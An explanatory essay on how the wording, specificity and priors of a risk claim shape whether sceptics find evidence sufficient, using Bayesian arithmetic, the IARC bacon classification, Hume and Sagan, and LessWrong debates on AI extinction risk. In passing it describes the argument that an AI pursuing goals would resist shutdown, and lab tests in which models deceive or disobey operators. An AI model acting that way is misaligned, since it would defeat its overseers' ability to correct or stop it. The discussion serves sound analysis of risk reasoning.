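# How the wording and specificity of a risk claim affect whether sceptics think the evidence supports it

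## What sceptics are judging when they say the evidence does not support a warning

Sceptics often respond to a warning by saying that the evidence does not support it. Whether that response is fair depends on the warning's wording as well as the evidence, because the same observations can be enough for a modest claim but far too little for a drastic one. This problem often comes up in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), where some researchers warn that AI could kill everyone. Many people who accept that AI systems make harmful mistakes find that warning unsupported.

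An invented case shows how one person can hold both views. Engineers test a program that steers delivery drones. They order it to land a hundred times, and four times it flies on. One engineer concludes that the software will cause accidents. A colleague with the same log in front of him concludes that the software will end humanity. The accident warning is a mundane claim, a risk claim of a familiar kind and moderate size. The extinction warning is an extravagant claim: unprecedented, extreme or strange. (The word describes how a claim sounds. An extravagant claim may be true.)

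A reader can accept the accident warning and reject the extinction warning without contradicting herself. A drone that ignores orders to land will probably hit something eventually. Human extinction would take a great many further steps, and the log contains nothing about any of them. She is a sceptic only in the sense that she doubts the extinction claim, and she denies that the evidence offered is enough to support it as worded.

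### Four judgements behind one phrase

Someone who says "the evidence does not support that" may be denying any of at least four things: that the claim is probably true, that the evidence makes it more likely, that the matter is worrying, or that anyone should do something about it. People switch between these meanings in conversation, which causes a good deal of arguing at cross purposes.

A positive result on a screening test for a rare disease makes the disease more likely than before but may still leave it unlikely, because most positive results for a rare disease can be false alarms. A patient who gets this result may well be right to say "I probably don't have it", but would be wrong to call the test worthless.

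Worry depends on the size of a harm as well as its probability. Homeowners, for example, insure against fires they do not expect. In *Processed Meats, Cancer, and Risk Communication* (2016), the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman suggests that an insurance salesperson will win more renewals by describing how awful a house fire would be than by insisting that the house will burn, though he cites no test of this.

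Deciding whether to act is separate from judging the evidence, because it also depends on costs and alternatives. *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation* recounts that the U.S. National Research Council separates risk assessment (using scientific data to describe the harm) from risk management (choosing a response) for roughly this reason. Saracci's *The hazards of hazard identification in environmental epidemiology* (2017) quotes the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who wanted the verdict on evidence to be "utterly independent of what hangs upon it". Hill also held that incomplete evidence does not justify postponing action that seems necessary. A regulator can follow both principles by finding a claim unproven and still restricting the product. Sceptics violate Hill's first principle if they reject an AI warning because they dislike the policy attached to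 it, as do advocates who overstate the evidence because the stakes are high.

Judgements of how well the evidence fits a warning should be grouped with judgements about probability. Worry and willingness to act are poor measures of fit, which matters because experiments with AI messages have mostly measured belief, worry or persuasion.

### How the same evidence moves two claims

We can state the drone case exactly using three terms. The prior is the probability that someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability she gives it after taking the evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the claim's probability unchanged and a ratio above 1 raises it.

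Suppose the reader gives the accident claim a prior of 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. She thinks accident-prone software would produce a log like this 50% of the time, and safe software 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10, so the odds become 30 to 7 and her posterior is 81%.

Suppose her prior for the extinction claim is one in a million, and that humanity-ending software would also produce such a log half the time. The likelihood ratio is much lower than 10, because software that won't end humanity may still be accident-prone, and would then produce such a log just as often. If the extinction claim is false, the chance of the log, averaged over the accident-prone and safe possibilities, is 18.5% (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05). The ratio is therefore about 2.7, and her posterior is under three in a million.

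So the log raises the probability of both claims but makes only one of them probable. One reason is that the claim about a threat to humanity has a tiny prior, which is what people have in mind when they say that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The other reason is that the log helps to distinguish dangerous software from safe software, but doesn't help to distinguish a threat to humanity from an ordinary nuisance. A sceptic could raise either objection, and they need different answers. More logs of the same kind would do very little to answer the second.

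A reader with a different prior would reach a different conclusion. Saracci illustrates this with two imaginary researchers, John and Jane, who assess whether a new molecule causes cancer. Three good cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, all point to harm. In past experience, such a result occurred for 80% of true carcinogens and 10% of harmless agents, a likelihood ratio of 8. John presumes molecules innocent and starts with a 5% probability that this one is a carcinogen. Jane looks instead at agents that were suspicious enough for an international cancer agency to examine. The agency had classed 200 of 998 as definitely or probably carcinogenic, so she starts at 20%. After taking the studies into account, John puts the odds at slightly more than 2 to 1 against the molecule being a carcinogen, while Jane puts them at 2 to 1 in favour.

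Neither Jane nor John has misread the studies. Saracci then weakens the evidence to a ratio of 4, which leaves Jane at even odds and John at 4.75 to 1 against. (Saracci prints 3.8 to 1, but his inputs give 4.75.) He concludes that priors matter more when the evidence is weak or unclear, and adds that real scientists seldom put numbers on their priors. People can therefore mistake a disagreement about priors for one about the studies.

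A claim can be made more specific or more concrete, and the two are easy to confuse. A more specific claim asserts more about what will happen, such as how, when or how badly. "The drones will hurt someone" becomes more specific as "the drones will hurt a cyclist before March". Making a claim more concrete means saying the same thing in more tangible words, as when "a fatality" becomes "a dead person". Evidence has to show more to support a more specific claim, but a careful writer can make a claim more concrete without adding to what the evidence must show.

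### Hazard, risk and the bacon sandwich

A hazard is something that can cause harm. A risk also includes how likely and how large the harm is. A well-known public confusion of the two began on 26 October 2015, when the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), put processed meat such as bacon and ham in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", which also contains tobacco smoking and asbestos. According to IARC's press release (2015), 22 experts had considered more than 800 studies and found sufficient evidence that eating processed meat causes colorectal cancer. They put red meat a step lower, in Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic". WHO's *Cancer* (2015) explains that studies of people had found an association between red meat and cancer but could not rule out chance, bias or some other difference between people who eat more of it and people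 who eat less.

When IARC called processed meat "carcinogenic", it meant that the meat can cause cancer. Its groups rank how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, and IARC (2018) states that they do not measure how likely cancer is at a given exposure. The classification scheme reproduced in *IARC Monographs* gives "probably" and "possibly" no quantitative significance. Experts do not have to be unanimous to place a substance in Group 1. Sandman reports that 15 of the 22 experts voted to put processed meat there, while the other seven abstained or preferred another category.

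IARC estimated that every 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily increases the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%. This is a relative increase, which means little without the baseline risk. Full Fact's *Processed meat isn't as big a cause of cancer as smoking* (2015) quotes the statistician David Spiegelhalter, who said that about 6 in 100 people would ordinarily get bowel cancer, and that the number would rise to 7 if all 100 ate a three-rasher bacon sandwich every day of their lives. Smoking a pack of cigarettes a day raises the chance of lung cancer from around 1 in 100 to more than 20 in 100. WHO attributed about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide to diets high in processed meat and about a million to tobacco.

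Spiegelhalter's sandwich makes 50 grams concrete without changing the quantity. But such translations can go wrong. Sandman found reporters equating the same 50 grams with anything from two to six strips of bacon. A warning about two strips is a much stronger claim than a warning about six, because it attributes the same risk to less bacon.

On 22 October, before IARC had announced its finding, the *Daily Mail* wrote that bacon, burgers and sausages were "as big a cancer threat as cigarettes". RNZ (2015) found that similar headlines spread from British papers to New Zealand within days. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, accepted that processed meat causes cancer but called the cigarette comparison inaccurate. Like the drone reader, it thought the evidence supported a mundane claim but not a larger one.

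Critics of IARC used the same confusion to play down the risk. According to Euronews (2015), one group pointed out that IARC had also linked sunshine, wine and coffee with cancer. But sharing a category with sunshine does not make bacon harmless, just as sharing one with cigarettes does not make it as deadly as cigarettes.

IARC is partly to blame. Sandman separates two questions, "How bad is it?" and "How sure are you?", and argues that IARC's press release let readers mistake an answer to the second for an answer to the first. He thinks that IARC did this on purpose, which is hard to check, though the release did quote an IARC official saying that the risk to an individual "remains small". The agency's own vocabulary probably added to the confusion. Until 2019, the title of the series in which it publishes these verdicts included the phrase "evaluation of carcinogenic risks". IARC then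 changed this to "identification of carcinogenic hazards", as its *Preamble 2019* (2019) records.

It is less clear how many ordinary readers were misled. Zec, Minto and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating Risk Regarding Food Consumption*, suppose that the average consumer took the announcement to mean "as dangerous as smoking", but they did not measure this. Sandman came across more reporters who called the announcement misleading than who seemed misled by it.

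The closest experimental evidence comes from Freudenstein, Croft and colleagues (2020). In *Framing effects in risk communication messages*, they showed people an IARC press release on mobile phones and cancer, either in its original form or with added text presenting it as a hazard identification or as a risk assessment. The hazard wording reduced the number who took the release for a risk assessment, but it did not change how large a risk people perceived. Across all the groups, people who believed that IARC had identified a hazard saw less risk and were less convinced that phones increase cancer risk. This is a correlation, so people who already thought phones were safe may have preferred the milder reading.

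### Sceptics about AI and the evidence put to them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. In arguments about AI, "sceptic" usually means someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction. Sceptics include AI researchers, economists, forecasters and laypeople, and many of them take other harms from AI seriously.

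People who warn of existential risk offer sceptics several kinds of evidence. One is argument, for instance that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Another is laboratory tests, in which researchers place an AI model in a staged situation and record whether it deceives or disobeys its operators. A third is incidents, which are harms or near misses involving systems already in use. The last is expert opinion, usually a survey in which specialists state their probability of catastrophe, known informally as p(doom).

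The distinction between hazard and risk applies fairly well to AI. A laboratory test in which a model deceives its operators resembles a finding by IARC, because it establishes that the system can do this under some circumstances. A sceptic can accept the result and still deny that extinction is likely, because the test did not measure likelihood or scale. Incidents show harm outside the laboratory, but the harm is moderate, so they bear most directly on claims about mundane harms. Arguments and expert opinion are about extinction itself, but a sceptic can reject a premise or ask what the experts are relying on beyond the same arguments.

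Saracci calls the step from the hypothesis that researchers can test to the question that people care about "entirely judgmental", and discusses mobile phones as a case. Scientists wanted to know whether radio-frequency energy causes cancer, but a large international study in the early 2000s could test only whether the phones then in use caused brain tumours within ten to twelve years of first exposure. Even the effect of tobacco on lung cancer would have been hard to detect over so short a time. A staged test of one AI model is much further from the question of human extinction than the phone study was from the question about cancer, and two people who agree on every result of the test can still disagree about what the results imply for extinction.

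## How much evidence a claim needs

People who doubt a drastic warning often quote the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The rule is roughly right, because a claim with a low prior probability needs evidence with a high likelihood ratio to become probable. But the rule can't be used to identify which claims are extraordinary, and much of the argument about AI is over which ones are.

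### From Hume to Sagan

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic defence of the rule in *Of Miracles* (1748), where he wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". Hume thought we trust witnesses only because experience has taught us that reports usually match the facts. When a witness reports something very unusual, we have to weigh that experience against our experience of how the world works. If someone told Hume that he had seen a dead man come back to life, Hume would ask whether it was less likely that the dead man had revived or that the witness was lying or mistaken, and reject the less likely explanation. So testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

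Hume also imagined strong testimony that a queen of England had died, been buried for a month, and then returned to rule for three more years. He said he would accept the public events, including parliament's proclamation of her successor, but conclude that the queen had faked her death. Sceptics about AI often reason similarly when they accept all the results of a laboratory test but reject the conclusion that someone else draws from them.

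The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace made the same argument in terms of probability in 1814. A witness may deceive or may have been deceived, and the less probable the event, the more probable these explanations become by comparison. Loxton (2012), in *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence*, collects Laplace's remarks along with many forgotten versions of the slogan. In 1824 a critic of the Quakers used one against their female prophets, and in 1911 Joseph Rinn, a friend of the magician Harry Houdini, used another against spirit mediums. In a book published that same year, a defender of spirit photography wrote that "extraordinary claims demand extraordinary evidence" and believed he was supplying it. Believers and debunkers could both use the slogan because they disagreed about what counted as enough evidence.

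The modern wording dates from the 1970s. Marcello Truzzi, a sociologist who helped to found the American sceptical movement, wrote in a 1975 letter that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof". He compared a witness who saw two men shaking hands with one who saw two men floating in the air. The first may be lying and the second telling the truth, Truzzi said, but scientists will ask more of the second because believing him would mean rebuilding their view of nature. The astronomer Carl Sagan changed "proof" to "evidence" and made the phrase famous. Mullins (2015), in *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, traces Sagan's version to the *Washington Post* of 16 December 1977, and *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?* notes that Sagan repeated it on his television series *Cosmos* in December 1980. (Loxton has Sagan using it by 1974, but the book he cites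 for this, *Broca's Brain*, came out in 1979.)

### The rule in odds form

The rule follows from the equation in the previous section:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 50 is strong by most standards. Someone who gives a claim a prior of 10% starts with odds of 1 to 9, and this evidence raises them to 50 to 9, or about 85%. Someone who gives a claim a prior of 0.01% starts at 1 to 9,999 and ends at 50 to 9,999, or about 0.5%. The first person now has good reason to believe the claim, but the second should still think it very probably false.

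So evidence can raise a claim's probability without making the claim credible, meaning more likely than not. The claim becomes credible only if the likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against it. The ratio must be above 9 for someone who initially gives the claim a 10% probability, and above 9,999 for someone who gives it 0.01%.

Hume's test for miracles compares how improbable the miracle is with how improbable a false report of it would be. Suppose that a miracle has a prior probability of one in a million, and that a witness would certainly report one if it happened. His report makes the miracle more likely than not only if he would falsely report one on fewer than about one in a million occasions when none happened. Hume described subtracting the weaker evidence from the stronger, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies, but his comparison of the two improbabilities still holds.

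On this reading, "extraordinary evidence" just means evidence with a very high likelihood ratio, and such evidence need not be exotic. McMahon, in *Carl Sagan was wrong ordinary evidence is enough*, gives the example of the absurd-sounding claim that you inhale a few molecules of Julius Caesar's dying breath every minute. Textbook facts and a little arithmetic are enough to establish it. A breath contains roughly ten thousand billion billion molecules, and the atmosphere contains roughly that number of breaths, so once the air has mixed, each breath you take should include about one of Caesar's molecules.

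McMahon takes this as a counterexample to Sagan's rule, but it better illustrates how the word "extraordinary" can mislead. An extravagant claim usually, though not always, has a low prior. The claim about Caesar sounds improbable, but anyone who knows the relevant facts has no reason to give it a low prior.

Several ordinary pieces of evidence can also together be as strong as one extraordinary piece. If three independent pieces each have a likelihood ratio of 50, their combined ratio is 125,000, which raises the 0.01% prior to about 93%. This calculation depends on independence. Three newspaper reports that rely on the same witness are worth little more than one, and the same is true of three AI tests that leave open the same innocent explanation.

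### "There is no evidence"

The person whose estimate rose from 0.01% to 0.5% might well say that there is no evidence for the claim. Taken literally, this is false, since the evidence has made the claim about fifty times more probable. He probably means that his prior was low and that the claim still seems very unlikely to him.

An exchange on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a regular subject, centred on this difference. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) with present methods would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger called Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) at 2.6%. He said Yudkowsky and Soares had not justified their near-certainty. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine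 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He called it "insane" to criticise an idea because the evidence for it is inconclusive, which he said is a problem with the evidence and not with the idea.

A commenter answered that if an idea lacks evidence, the problem does seem to be with the idea. Harms asked him to imagine hearing, before telescopes, that the planets are worlds like ours and that several have moons, with only a convoluted philosophical argument as support. A listener who thought the claim 1% likely beforehand, and still does, should say "my prior is low". He shouldn't cite the lack of proof as an argument against the moons, because a bad argument for moons is no reason to think there aren't any.

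The commenter was not persuaded. He said that before telescopes, people could just as plausibly have guessed that the planets had other kinds of men on them, or vegetation, or rocky surfaces and air. He argued that if someone guessed right without evidence, people might later remember him as a visionary, but he would only have been lucky.

Harms then edited his comment to replace the planets and their moons with "wild idea X", because he thought the example was distracting and his point did not depend on whether the claim was true. The change made the argument fairer in one way, since modern readers know that planets have moons and the original example made the doubter look foolish from the start.

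But the edit also hid the commenter's best point. The moons claim deserved a low prior largely because it had so many rivals, and nobody can say how many rivals "X" has. The commenter's guess that "the planets have men on them" also asserts much more than "the planets have rocky surfaces", because it requires everything that men need to live. Someone who had seen only moving lights in the sky could sensibly give those two claims very different priors.

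The commenter also argued that if the foremost expert writes a whole book for a thesis and a reader finds no convincing evidence in it, the reader should count that against the thesis. Harms agreed that missing evidence can be evidence against a claim, but only when the claim predicts that the evidence would be there. His example was an argument for doom that predicted all AI systems of the present size would be obviously sociopathic.

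Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose an expert could write a convincing book 60% of the time if her thesis were true and 20% of the time if it were false. An unconvincing book then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 divided by 0.8, or one half, and a reader who gave the thesis a 10% chance should lower that to about 5%. Now suppose the book is a short introduction that would fail to convince a careful reader 90% of the time whether or not the thesis is true. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the reader's estimate should not change. Harms's view is close to this second case. He describes the book as deliberately short and thinks a lay reader who finished it as pessimistic as its authors would be making a mistake.

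That is a reasonable defence of the thesis, but it also supports much of the reviewer's criticism. If a book could not have justified near-certainty, a reader who says this one didn't is right. He would be wrong only if he took that failure as proof that the danger is small.

Harms would rather people compare evidence than final probabilities. In his example, the same evidence moves one person from 80% to 99% and another from 0.2% to 5%. Both have applied a likelihood ratio of roughly 25, so they agree almost exactly about how strong the evidence is, even though they would sound like bitter opponents in a debate.

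### Is an AI catastrophe an extraordinary claim?

David Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, applies Sagan's rule to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of them believe that existential risk is very high, and many expect very rapid growth in AI. Thorstad says most observers regard such claims as extraordinary. Effective altruists therefore need to give "many excellent reasons" for them. It isn't enough to show that a catastrophe is physically possible, that present evidence doesn't rule it out, or that a few considerations point towards it.

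Thorstad's two worked examples are not about AI. In one, the economist Robin Hanson looked at more than 100,000 reported UFO sightings and judged that at least a thousand were both hard to explain and dramatic. Hanson gave substantial weight to the possibility that secret groups on Earth or beyond it were behind some of them. Thorstad objects that Hanson hardly argues against the usual explanation, that the witnesses were mistaken, even though most people explain sightings of ghosts and Bigfoot that way.

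The other example is Yudkowsky's claim that the Bank of Japan's tight monetary policy cost the country trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky said that real output had been falling and that growth reached 2.3% as soon as the bank changed course in 2013. Thorstad cites Matthew Barnett, who found in official data that output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the global recession, and saw no clear change in the trend afterwards. Even Scott Sumner, the economics blogger Yudkowsky had relied on, thought "trillions" was excessive, although he believed the new policy had raised output. Many sceptics respond to claims about AI in much the same way, accepting the moderate version and rejecting the drastic one.

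Both cases show that clever people sometimes make big claims on thin evidence, but not that the claim of AI catastrophe is as extraordinary as claims about UFOs. For that comparison, Thorstad relies mainly on the opinion of most observers, and he ends his essay by asking effective altruists for their evidence, which is fair. But most people may find a claim extraordinary either because they know of facts that make it improbable or because they have never thought about it, and only the first is a good reason for a low prior.

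Some people who worry about AI reply that they are not making an extraordinary claim at all. The LessWrong post *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* derives AI ruin from five premises:

- AI keeps getting better and never gets worse.
- Greater intelligence always helps an agent to succeed.
- Nobody knows how to align AI with human values.
- Resources are finite, so AI will compete with people for them.
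- Nobody can stop an AI that is more intelligent than humans.

The author concludes that we should ordinarily expect AI to be dangerous, and that people who call it safe are the extremists. He thinks optimists picture one film-like scenario, find it improbable, and forget how many other ways things could go wrong.

Commenters raised several objections to this. One was that a commercially useful AI has to do roughly what its users want, so companies must already know how to align AI to some degree. The author could answer that methods good enough for today's systems will fail on a superintelligence. The commenter who raised the objection thought this answer would assume a sudden jump from today's systems to superintelligence, with no chance to improve the methods along the way.

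Another commenter objected to the form of the argument, because everyone thinks their beliefs follow naturally from what they know. If that were enough to make a claim ordinary, nobody would ever have made a claim that was extraordinary by their own standards. A third commenter doubted the premises. AI may keep improving without improving forever or overtaking humans soon, and many people find it hard to believe that nobody could stop a dangerous AI. The argument seems to depend mostly on the fifth premise, that AI cannot be stopped. A reader who found extinction far-fetched would probably find that premise far-fetched for the same reasons.

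As the essayist Gwern explains, someone who is confident that a valid argument's conclusion is false can take the argument as showing that one of its premises is false. Sceptics who do this can be reasonable, since a very low prior for extinction is also a reason to doubt any set of premises that entails it. To persuade these sceptics, the premises would need support from outside the argument. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace sets out a more guarded version of the case, though she sees holes in it. She first argues that superhuman systems are likely to pursue goals, partly because goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable. A sceptic could check that claim without having any view on extinction.

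The commenter who attacked the five premises still agreed with the post's conclusion. He thought that the average person already believes AI is dangerous, so the optimist holds the unusual view. But he conceded that polls conflict on whether most people often worry about AI wiping out humanity. The claim that AI is dangerous can be ordinary even though the claim that AI will probably kill everyone is extraordinary. Thorstad is arguing about very high levels of existential risk, so showing that most people expect some danger from powerful machines does not answer him.

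Which side is making the extraordinary claim depends on the prior probability as well as the stated one. Harms accused Bentham's Bulldog of overconfidence, on the grounds that a 2.6% chance of catastrophe means a 97.4% chance of avoiding one. A commenter replied with the example of someone giving an obscure blogger a 55% chance of winning the next American presidential election, which would be wildly overconfident even though 55% is close to even. If the blogger's prior chance of winning were one in ten million, reaching 55% would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about twelve million. Someone who began 90% sure that AI would go well would need a ratio of only about 4 to reach 97.4%.

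### What to compare AI with

People usually set a prior by asking how often similar things have happened before. They need a comparison class, the group of cases they count as similar, and different people can choose different classes.

Hume discusses an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume says the prince "reasoned justly", even though he was wrong, because nothing in his experience resembled ice. All the water he had seen was liquid, but he had seen it only in a warm climate. Hume adds that people in Sumatra could not be sure what happened to water in Moscow in winter, because however much water they had observed, they had never seen it in the cold.

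Someone who compares AI with earlier technology scares will give extinction a very low prior, because people have often predicted that an invention would bring disaster and humanity is still here. This record is a little less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be left to count a warning of extinction that came true. The record is still good evidence against warnings of smaller catastrophes, which would have left survivors.

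Someone who compares AI with encounters between a more capable group and a less capable one will start from a much higher estimate of the risk. The five-premise post makes this comparison, pointing out that a slight edge in intelligence allowed humans to dominate the Earth. Under Harms's post, commenters argued over what the comparison implies. One noted that people who build a house don't usually kill every ant in the garden. Another pointed out that pesticides and hydroelectric dams destroy far more than that. The first agreed but observed that humans have not driven most species extinct, so the comparison suggests a risk without justifying 99% certainty.

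A contributor to *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* prefers social scientists' models of war, which he regards as better tested than speculation about AI. He says these models rarely predict war as the normal state of affairs, even between parties with conflicting aims and very unequal power. The two sides would have to argue about whether the models still apply when one party can copy itself and may not need the other.

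A reference class can be too narrow to be useful. Another commenter imagined a man who concludes that his own chance of being murdered is 50% because one of his two best friends was murdered. The murder rate for the whole population would be a far better starting point, though he might reasonably raise his estimate somewhat if he and his friend lived in the same dangerous place.

The two priors in the earlier calculation could belong to two people who chose different reference classes, with 0.01% coming from past technology scares and 10% from encounters with stronger rivals. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 50 would take the first person to 0.5% and the second to 85%. More evidence of the same kind would eventually bring them together, but it would often be quicker to ask which class AI belongs in. The prince needed a reason to think that cold countries were unlike his own more than he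 needed further reports of frost. For AI, someone warning of the risk might show that a system pursues goals and works around attempts to stop it, which earlier technologies did not do.

### How the question divides the possibilities

When people have no obvious comparison class, the wording of a question can supply a prior. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich demonstrated this in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003). They asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the coming week, and others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both questions are about the same event, but the first suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be hottest or that it won't, and someone who knew nothing else might give each a probability of one half. The second suggests seven possibilities, one for each day, each with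 a probability of one seventh.

In four studies, people's answers leaned towards the starting point that the question's wording suggested. The weather was the same under each wording, so the difference had to come from how people divided up the possibilities.

If the weather result carries over to AI, the wording of a question could also change how likely people think extinction is. "Will AI cause human extinction?" suggests two outcomes, which may pull an undecided person's estimate towards 50%. "What will be the most important effect of AI?" makes extinction one of many possible answers, alongside unemployment, medical advances and more convincing spam, so the same person may give a much lower estimate. People who already hold firm views about AI would probably change their estimates less.

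The planets exchange and the five-premise post both involve a choice of this kind. The commenter listed rival guesses about the planets, which made any one of them look like a lucky pick. The post contrasted one film-like scenario with the many other ways for AI to ruin everything, which made ruin look like the normal outcome. A sceptic could reply with an equally long list of ways for things to turn out fine. Neither list shows how probable its items are, and splitting "AI stays under control" into ten varieties does not make that outcome more likely.

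## What happens when detail is added to a risk claim

Explaining how a disaster could happen may leave the warning unchanged or make it a stronger claim. "The drones will hurt someone, in a collision, a battery fire or some other way" means the same as "the drones will hurt someone". "The drones will hurt someone in a battery fire" is more specific, so it can't be more probable than the general claim. People who argue about AI catastrophe often mistake an example of how it could happen for a prediction, or defend a prediction as though it were only an example.

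### Chains and routes

Under the conjunction rule, two events together are never more probable than either one alone. If a story needs all of its steps to happen, its probability is the chance of the first step, multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If there are six steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole story is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so the story is unlikely even though each step is likely.

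The arithmetic works the other way when any one of several routes would be enough. Suppose a disaster could come about by ten independent routes, each with a 5% chance. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of disaster is about 40%, even though each route is unlikely on its own.

Both figures change if the parts depend on one another. Suppose all ten routes require an AI that wants people out of the way and can outwit them, and there is a 20% chance that someone builds one. If each route would then have a 25% chance of working, each still has a 5% chance overall. The chance of disaster is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.75¹⁰), or about 19%, and adding more routes could never raise it above 20%. Dependence can also make a chain more probable than it looks. If the first of the six steps has an 80% chance, but its success would raise the chance of each later step to 95%, the whole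 chain has about a 62% chance.

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a 2023 LessWrong post, includes Jack Rabuck's explanation of why this arithmetic divides people. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and the post is about systems that can do science at least as well as humans.) Rabuck had listened to a four-hour interview in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel kept calling Yudkowsky's conclusion "wild". He thought Patel was picturing human extinction as the end of a long chain, so that breaking any link would save us, while Yudkowsky was picturing survival as the end of the chain. If humanity must get six difficult things right, with an 80% chance of each, its chance of survival is 26%.

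Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, similarly says in the post that many paths lead to disaster for every one that leads to utopia. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that a reader can reject many of the detailed assumptions and still expect most outcomes to be terrible once the intelligence that matters is no longer human. The post applies the same reasoning to AI's abilities. Speed, mathematical skill or the capacity to run on more hardware might each let AI overtake human scientists quickly, whereas an AI that stayed near human level for years would have to hit a narrow target.

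The case for AI catastrophe seems to require several conditions to hold together, after which any one of many routes could lead to disaster. The conditions are that AI becomes far more capable than people, that its aims conflict with ours, and that attempts to stop it fail. Someone can reasonably doubt any of these. If they all hold, there may well be dozens of ways for things to end badly. Listing those ways won't persuade a sceptic who doubts the conditions. A sceptic who finds a flaw in one way AI could kill everyone also hasn't answered someone who accepts the conditions.

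Combining the probabilities of separate routes to catastrophe can easily inflate the total. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 areas of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, both far short of extinction. If the 18 areas were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. But one disaster could belong to several areas, as a cyberattack might also count as a case of dangerous capabilities. If all 18 estimates referred to the same event, the total could be as low as 10%.

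### When a detailed disaster seems likelier

People do not naturally obey the conjunction rule, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983). In April 1982, they asked 245 Canadian students to estimate the chance of a disaster the following year. Half were asked about a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half were asked about an earthquake in California that would cause a flood and drown more than 1,000 people. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood. The second estimate should not have been higher, because the California flood is one of the floods the first group was asked about.

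Professionals did no better when Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group gave a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union an average chance of 0.14%. Another group gave a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break an average chance of 0.47%, more than three times as high. The average estimate for a 30% drop in American oil consumption was 0.22% on its own and 0.36% when combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

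Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. A forecaster who reads about Poland thinks an invasion might well end diplomatic relations, so he gives a higher probability without allowing enough for how unlikely the invasion is.

No forecaster gave contradictory answers, because each saw only one version of the question. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a danger that the others had overlooked, in which case the higher number could be the better estimate. That explanation does not apply to another experiment, in which each of 115 students saw both statements. They read about a Mr F., chosen at random from a health survey, and had to say which was more probable: that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of the students, 58% wrongly chose the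 second. When the experimenters gave the age to a different man, Mr G., the share of errors fell to 29%. The added detail therefore had more effect when it helped to explain the heart attack.

Adding a motive to a claim can make it seem more likely, just as adding a cause can. Students read about a secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling and ranked the possible conclusions of a police investigation into him by likelihood. 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. The figure rose to 50% when the said reason for the killing was to stop the employee talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect if it explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have come to mind anyway.

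If those conditions carry over to AI, the same detail could help a warning with one audience and harm it with another. "AI will wipe us out because it will resist being switched off" gives a motive that many listeners won't have thought of. Those who find the motive plausible may consider this claim more likely than "AI will wipe us out", while those who find it silly have no reason to. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* warns more generally that the details futurists add can make a prediction seem more plausible while making it less probable.

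Tversky and Kahneman also noticed that people who judge by stories tend to overestimate the chance of an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, and underestimate the chance of one that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. For AI, this bias could lead people to overrate either a neat story in which a machine takes over step by step or one in which engineers test each system, fix its faults and keep control.

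### When listing examples lowers belief

A speaker can also add detail without narrowing the claim, by replacing a general description with a list of particular ways it could happen and ending the list with "or some other way". This is called unpacking, and logically it should not change the claim's probability.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained why it usually does move. On their account, people judge descriptions of events, and the judgement depends on how much evidence each description brings to mind. They called that evidence support. If s(H) is the support for a hypothesis H and s(A) the support for its alternative A, then

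judged probability of H = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Suppose someone's support for "AI will cause a disaster" is 3 units and her support for "it won't" is 7, so her judged probability of a disaster is 3/10, or 30%. She then reads a list that includes two kinds of disaster she had forgotten, and her support for "AI will cause a disaster" rises to 5. Her judged probability becomes 5/12, or about 42%, though the question has not changed.

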